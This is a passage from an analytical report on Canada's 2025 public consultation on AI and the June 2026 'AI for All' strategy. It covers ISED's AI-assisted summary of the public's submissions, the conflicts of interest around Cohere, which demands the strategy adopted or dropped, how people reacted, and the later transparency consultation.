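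That conclusion depends partly on the researchers' interpretation. One of them did the initial coding and the others discussed and refined it, but they did not measure how often they agreed. They also studied the descriptions of the systems, not how departments used them. Still, the omissions they found match the gaps in ISED's account of its human review.

### Cohere's several roles

Cohere supplied one of the models. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat on the Task Force, as did Patrick Pichette, whose firm is a major investor in Cohere. Because ISED used the same approach on the Task Force reports, it presumably used a Cohere model to help analyze Pineau's advice and Pichette's proposal to make Cohere a national champion. The Logic reported that the government also named a Cohere executive to its AI advisory council when it changed the council's membership in March 2025.

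Geist, Scassa and Attard-Frost did not raise this overlap in their critiques of the summary. There is no evidence that it affected the results. A model's supplier does not normally choose how a customer's responses are labeled, and ISED also used three competitors' models and human reviewers. The summary does not favour Cohere either. It leaves out Pichette's proposal and mentions the company only as the source of a model and as Pineau's employer.

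The other developers also had an interest in the outcome. OpenAI could have benefited from Keating's proposed incentives for data centres, and Google sells cloud services that proposed sovereignty laws could affect. ISED would have had difficulty finding a leading model whose developer had no stake in Canadian AI policy, but it could have disclosed the connections in a sentence or two. Instead, readers have to compare the list of models on page 5 with the list of members on page 19 to find these connections.

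### Publishing the responses

Critics disagreed about whether ISED had published the public's answers. In a post dated February 4, Geist (2026) wrote that the government had posted the experts' reports, "unlike the public survey responses". But the ISED catalogue record lists the file of responses as published and last modified on February 2.

Geist was probably mistaken. The *Summary of Inputs* directed readers to the open-data portal for "the dataset of input received from the public", and Attard-Frost described the file's contents the week after the release. A webinar notice on Mondaq (2026) also lists the submissions among the material ISED released in early February. The file may have become visible shortly after its catalogue date.

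The data file would have been easy to miss because the link in the *Summary of Inputs* leads to the portal's general search page. On February 2, Solomon told MPs that the department had posted the Task Force reports and "the summaries of the 11,000 interventions and contributions", according to openparliament.ca. Anyone who relied on that statement could have concluded that the original answers were still private.

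Scassa considered the prompt release one of the best things about the process. Researchers and journalists did not have to file access-to-information requests and wait for the results, and she argued that this "should become standard government practice." Because the experts' reports and the public's answers were online, Geist could compare ISED's summary with the experts' advice, and BetaKit could count words in the public's answers. Attard-Frost's questions about privacy also depended on ISED's openness, since nobody outside government would have known that three of the models were American if the ministry had not named them.

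Her argument is strongest for the text of the answers, which outsiders need to check the summary. They have less need for each person's exact age group, location and employer. ISED could have published every answer with identifying passages removed and put the demographic details in separate tables, though this would have made it harder to compare, for example, what younger and older respondents wanted.

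## What the June 2026 strategy took up

Carney launched ISED's 50-page plan, *AI for All*, eight months after the consultation opened. *AI for All* has three aims (trust, opportunity and sovereignty) and devotes two of its six pillars to each. It calls trust the "north star", largely because people who distrust AI won't use it. Wider use of AI connects the three aims, and the central target is to raise the share of businesses that use it from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034.

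The government also promised a public supercomputer by 2031, basic AI training for everyone, AI agents for all post-secondary students, and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people. A new $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund would sometimes buy shares in AI companies. The strategy's new funding adds up to about $2.36 billion, and *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (Riehl, 2026) reports a similar total. Three programs for businesses make up $1.7 billion of this: the growth fund, $700 million for computing, and $500 million for regional adoption and commercialization. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies AI risks, gets $50 million, or about 2 percent of the total. These amounts don't measure how much protection people will get, since a strict law can cost the government very little.

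The 60 percent target may be easier to reach than it looks. In Riehl's *Canada’s AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem* (2026), Task Force member Arvind Gupta called it "extremely ambitious" but worthwhile. But the 12 percent starting point came from a survey that was already a year old. In July, ISED cited newer Statistics Canada figures showing that 19.2 percent of companies had used AI to produce goods or services, up seven points in a year. From there, reaching 60 percent by 2034 would take about five points a year. Growth could still slow, because 78 percent of the firms that had not adopted AI did not see how it would benefit what they sell.

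In his foreword, Solomon wrote of the consultation's participants that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". He called it the "pragmatic and prudent approach" that Canadians had asked for. In February, ISED had described respondents' wishes more strongly, reporting that they wanted a "cautious, sovereignty-focused approach". A plan to increase business use of AI fivefold, which ISED said it must carry out "with urgency", is hard to call cautious. The strategy mentions the consultation only in the foreword, and ISED did not link any particular measure to what respondents wrote.

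### Eight demands

The table shows how the strategy addressed eight demands from the *Summary of Inputs*. "Deferred" means the government accepted the goal but left the rules for later.

| Demand | Result | Closest passage in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy for everyone | Adopted | A national initiative offering "entry-level AI training accessible to all Canadians" |
| Sovereign computing | Adopted | "A world-leading public supercomputer" and large data centres under Canadian control |
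| Government as an early customer | Adopted | The federal government as "a strategic anchor customer" |
| Risk-based regulation | Partly adopted | New privacy and online safety laws, but no general AI act |
| Independent audits | Partly adopted | "Transparent evaluations of AI models" by the Safety Institute; a certification program |
| Less energy and water use by data centres | Deferred | A plan to link new data centres with "robust environmental standards" |
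| Strict liability | Absent | A promise to "hold those responsible for online harms accountable" |
| Consent and pay for creators | Absent | $50 million to help creators use AI "on their own terms" |

The government adopted the three demands it could meet by spending money or buying products. The two it left out would have put new costs on AI companies. Eight demands are too few to prove a pattern, but other requests fit it. Respondents and experts wanted faster immigration for researchers, and the strategy expands a fast-track program for skilled workers. Respondents also wanted penalties for companies that break AI rules, and the strategy proposes none beyond any in the privacy and online safety laws.

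The rating for regulation is generous. A risk-based law puts stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. ISED acknowledged that AI will make "consequential decisions" about hiring, lending and health care, but it did not propose a law requiring companies to test such systems first. In its bulletin *Canada’s National AI Strategy*, the law firm Fasken interprets the omission as a sign that the failed AI act will not return soon.

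Instead, the government is regulating particular problems. *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported on launch day that the promised privacy and online safety bills were not yet public. By late July the government had tabled both. Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for private companies. According to Fasken, Bill C-34 would regulate social media and some AI chatbots, with duties that include responding to users in crisis and keeping records. ISED's July paper also listed two newly passed laws, one against sexual deepfakes made without consent and one against AI-enabled election misinformation. Canada would still have no general AI law that someone could rely on if, for example, an AI system rejected their loan application.

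The audits are also weaker than the ones respondents asked for. The Safety Institute is a government body, and the strategy does not require companies to let it examine their models. The new Canada Trusted AI Certification is voluntary, though the government could later require it, for example in its purchasing rules.

The strategy adopted sovereign computing, but Canada would still depend heavily on foreign companies. ISED cited an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The partnerships it was finalizing would supply 850 megawatts by then, about 15 percent of that need. Large cloud companies would provide much of the rest, and the government will "continue to welcome that foreign investment" where it benefits Canadians. This is a compromise between Task Force members who wanted foreign companies to build data centres and those who wanted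 Canadian control. The *Summary of Inputs* had left out the first group's view, so the strategy must have drawn on another source for it, perhaps the Task Force reports.

On the environment, ISED set no limit on how much water or electricity a data centre may use. It promised standards in a text box rather than in the list of key actions, and most of the box describes Canada's clean grid and cold climate as advantages over competitors. The Task Force also discussed energy largely as a competitive advantage, while members of the public had raised it mainly as a worry.

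The demands for strict liability and payment for creators both appear in the *Summary of Inputs*, so ISED's language models had not missed them. The government knew about both and chose to leave them out of the strategy. The lack of counts may have made that choice easier, because critics could not say how many respondents had made each demand.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Much of what the government adopted was already its policy. The Safety Institute, the Compute Access Fund and ISED's Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy all existed before the consultation, and *AI for All* refers to "more than $2 billion in existing investments" in computing. The privacy and online safety bills revived work from the Trudeau years.

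Even the strategy's structure resembles Solomon's earlier plans. By August 2025 he had set four priorities: sovereignty, public trust, growth of the AI sector and adoption. Ten months later, the strategy's diagram showed trust, opportunity and sovereignty, linked by adoption. ISED had also asked the public how much sovereign computing Canada would need, so it was bound to receive answers that favoured sovereign computing.

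A match between the responses and the strategy is evidence of influence only if it would have been less likely without the consultation. If the government had a 95 percent chance of funding domestic computing without influence from the responses, and a 99 percent chance with it, the match would be only 1.04 times as likely with influence. A reader who initially gave influence a 50 percent chance would then raise that to about 51 percent. For a measure that nobody had planned, the chances might be 5 percent without influence and 40 percent with it. That match would be eight times as likely with influence, and the same reader would go from 50 percent to about 89 percent.

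An early draft, such as an outline from September 2025, would be much better evidence because readers could compare it with the final version and see what changed. According to Riehl, the CBC reported on a leaked draft that included the $500 million fund, but only days before the launch. A draft that late would already contain any changes the consultation had caused.

Stated reasons would also help show whether the consultation influenced the strategy, though a government can cite a consultation for something it had already decided. ISED wrote that buying shares in technology companies would help them grow, secure Canada's AI supply chain and give Canadians a share of the profits. It cited similar policies in France, Japan and the United States, but no responses to the consultation. In *Q&A*, Soltys (2026) asked Solomon why the government should promote one particular technology. Without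 mentioning the consultation, Solomon answered that everyone should have a chance to benefit and compared AI with rural broadband, public broadcasting and pencils in schools.

The third kind of evidence is a change of position, and online safety is the best candidate. In 2025 Solomon wanted to move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm. Taylor Owen's Task Force report then advised bringing back the Online Harms Act, extending it to AI platforms and having a Digital Safety Commission enforce it. Bill C-34 matches this advice in unusually specific ways, since it would create a commission with that name and cover some chatbots.

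The match with Owen's advice still has other explanations. The earlier online harms bill had included the commission, so only its extension to chatbots was new. By June 2026 the government had other reasons to regulate chatbots, including the Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports of suicides by teenagers who had confided in them. In The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), technology lawyer Cynthia Khoo attributed the strategy's attention to chatbots and sexual deepfakes to news coverage and public outcry. Owen's advice may have affected how the government regulated chatbots more than whether it did so.

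The consultation could also have had effects that are not visible in the strategy. Google and Cohere had both asked the government to make clear in law that training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but the strategy does not propose this. Objections from artists may have helped to prevent it, or the government may not have decided yet. ISED could clear up much of this by publishing the main demands, with its response to each and a short reason.

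### Reactions to the strategy

Technology companies mostly liked the strategy's goals but wanted more detail. Deschamps (2026) reported in *Tech industry hopeful about AI strategy but longing for more details* that they thought its success would depend on how Carney carried it out. In The Canadian Press' *Quick Quotes* (2026), an OpenAI vice-president welcomed the strategy and Mozilla's president praised its support for open-source AI. Louis Têtu, a Task Force member and the executive chairman of the software company Coveo, told Riehl that the strategy was "beyond my expectations". Benjamin Bergen, who by then ran the national venture capital association, welcomed its ambition. He had advised the government against broad new AI rules, and the strategy contains none.

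Others in the industry thought the focus on adoption was a mistake. Daniel Wigdor, who runs the company AXL, told Riehl that Canada would be training people to be good customers of American brands, since foreign companies make most of the AI that Canadians could adopt. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators found some promising measures but no clear plan for building globally competitive companies. These objections resemble the worries about foreign dominance in the public's answers. The strategy responds to them with the growth fund and government purchasing, but it sets a numerical target for how many businesses use AI and none for how many use Canadian AI.

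Unions agreed with parts of the strategy. The Canadian Labour Congress welcomed what it called the government's proactive approach but asked for stronger AI laws and independent oversight. *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), from NUPGE, a federation of public-sector unions, credits the strategy with explaining why Canada needs control over AI systems that hold sensitive data. But NUPGE argued that only public ownership could guarantee that control, because a foreign company can buy a Canadian one. It also pointed out that the government wants workers to help shape how employers use AI but proposed no changes to labour law. Job losses were among the public's most frequent worries in ISED's summary, and the strategy responds mainly with training, job placements and a promise of "pro-worker" technology.

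Legal experts focused on regulation. Solomon has said that AI rules should be "light, tight and right", and Teresa Scassa said in National Magazine's *Canada’s AI strategy* that the government had achieved only "light". In the same article, Brent Arnold of the Canadian Internet Society predicted that a series of laws on related subjects would not work, although he thought the government might still try again with an AI bill. Scassa praised the emphasis on literacy, since businesses can't adopt AI well without understanding what it would do for them. Michael Geist argued that poorly designed internet policies would raise barriers to the AI adoption the government wants.

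Owen did not think it was enough to put the protections in separate bills. In a post quoted in *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?* (Rieger, 2026), he wrote that including them substantively in the strategy would have shown Canadians that their safety and rights were a core part of the country's AI ambitions. The bills that followed within weeks address part of this complaint, but not Blair Attard-Frost's objection in The Walrus that certification and the other assurance measures appear to be voluntary for AI companies. Attard-Frost recommended town halls across the country and a white paper on proposed laws, both of which would give people something more definite to respond to than 26 broad questions.

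In the same article, Alissa Centivany and four colleagues made the most direct criticism of how the government used the consultation. They wrote that many of the perspectives in the 11,000 submissions "received little attention or were omitted entirely" from the strategy. The table supports this, at least for liability and creators. They also took the use of AI to review the submissions as a sign that the government did not value public input. The omissions don't show this, because the missing demands appeared in the results of the AI analysis, and officials who had read every response by hand could have left them out of the strategy too.

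Fenwick McKelvey, a communications professor who was involved in the People's Consultation, said he did not hear its participants' voices in the strategy. Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, questioned the claim that Canadians want "safe, reliable, and sovereign AI", since the strategy itself reports that half of them see AI as a threat to humanity. She objected that the government treats this distrust as a problem to fix with literacy training instead of trying to understand it.

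### Copyright and data centres

The strategy does not mention copyright. Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* reports that Solomon had promised in the summer of 2025 that the strategy would address it. Respondents to ISED's consultation had asked for opt-in consent, under which a company could use a work to train AI only if its creator had agreed beforehand.

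Creators and publishers had made similar requests in a separate 2024 copyright consultation, according to *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026), a Canadian Press report. The House of Commons heritage committee recommended an opt-in rule in April 2026, two months before the strategy came out. Neither the consultations nor the committee's recommendation had produced a decision by late June.

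News Media Canada and the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions then asked the government simply to state, as Australia's government has, that it would not create a broad exception letting companies copy protected works for AI training. The coalition's director said such a statement would help a licensing market develop, because companies would have less reason to wait for free access. Both groups thought Culture Minister Marc Miller's earlier comments showed he was close to their position.

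News Media Canada also suggested requiring the government's AI suppliers to pledge not to use content without permission. The government had adopted the demand that it be an early customer but left out the demand that AI companies get permission to use content, and the pledge would link the two. It would also affect Cohere, which the strategy describes as a Canadian success and which a group of publishers is suing in the United States for allegedly copying their articles. The government could add the pledge to its contracts without waiting for Parliament to amend the Copyright Act.

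The strategy promises clean energy and strong standards for data centres, but that promise would mean little to people living near them if it did not apply to actual projects. Pawlick-Potts gave the example of Wonder Valley, a very large data centre planned for Alberta. She said that current plans would power it with natural gas and that the province had exempted it from an environmental impact assessment. She wanted Ottawa to step in, as did Chief Sheldon Sunshine, who had asked for a full federal review.

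### The 2026 transparency consultation

ISED consulted the public again from July 23 to September 23, 2026, on one part of the strategy, AI transparency. It asked about identifying AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, providing consistent information about such systems, tracking serious incidents, and keeping track of what AI agents do. Some of these subjects had come up in 2025, when respondents asked for clear disclosure of AI use and Shelly Bruce of the Task Force wanted companies to report serious incidents and near misses.

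The new consultation was better designed in several ways. It lasted about twice as long, and people knew before they answered that ISED might process their feedback with AI tools. ISED also published a discussion paper explaining each problem, what companies and other governments were already doing, and where people disagreed. On AI-generated content, for example, ISED asked whether a photograph that a phone had processed with AI should need a label. It also warned that if labels appeared everywhere, people might ignore them or assume that anything unlabelled was real.

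Unlike several of the 2025 questions, the paper left room for people who wanted no new rules by asking where existing laws and companies' own measures were already adequate. A narrower subject also makes a consultation's influence easier to trace. If most well-argued submissions opposed a particular kind of label and the government dropped it, the connection would be fairly clear.

The discussion paper contains one of the few explicit uses of the 2025 results. ISED cited them, along with opinion polls, as evidence that Canadians worry about privacy, job losses, false information and the environmental effects of AI, but did not use them to justify a specific measure.

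ISED also said the government would review the transparency submissions and publish a *What We Heard* report. It did not give a date or commit to including counts, prompts or a response to each main demand.
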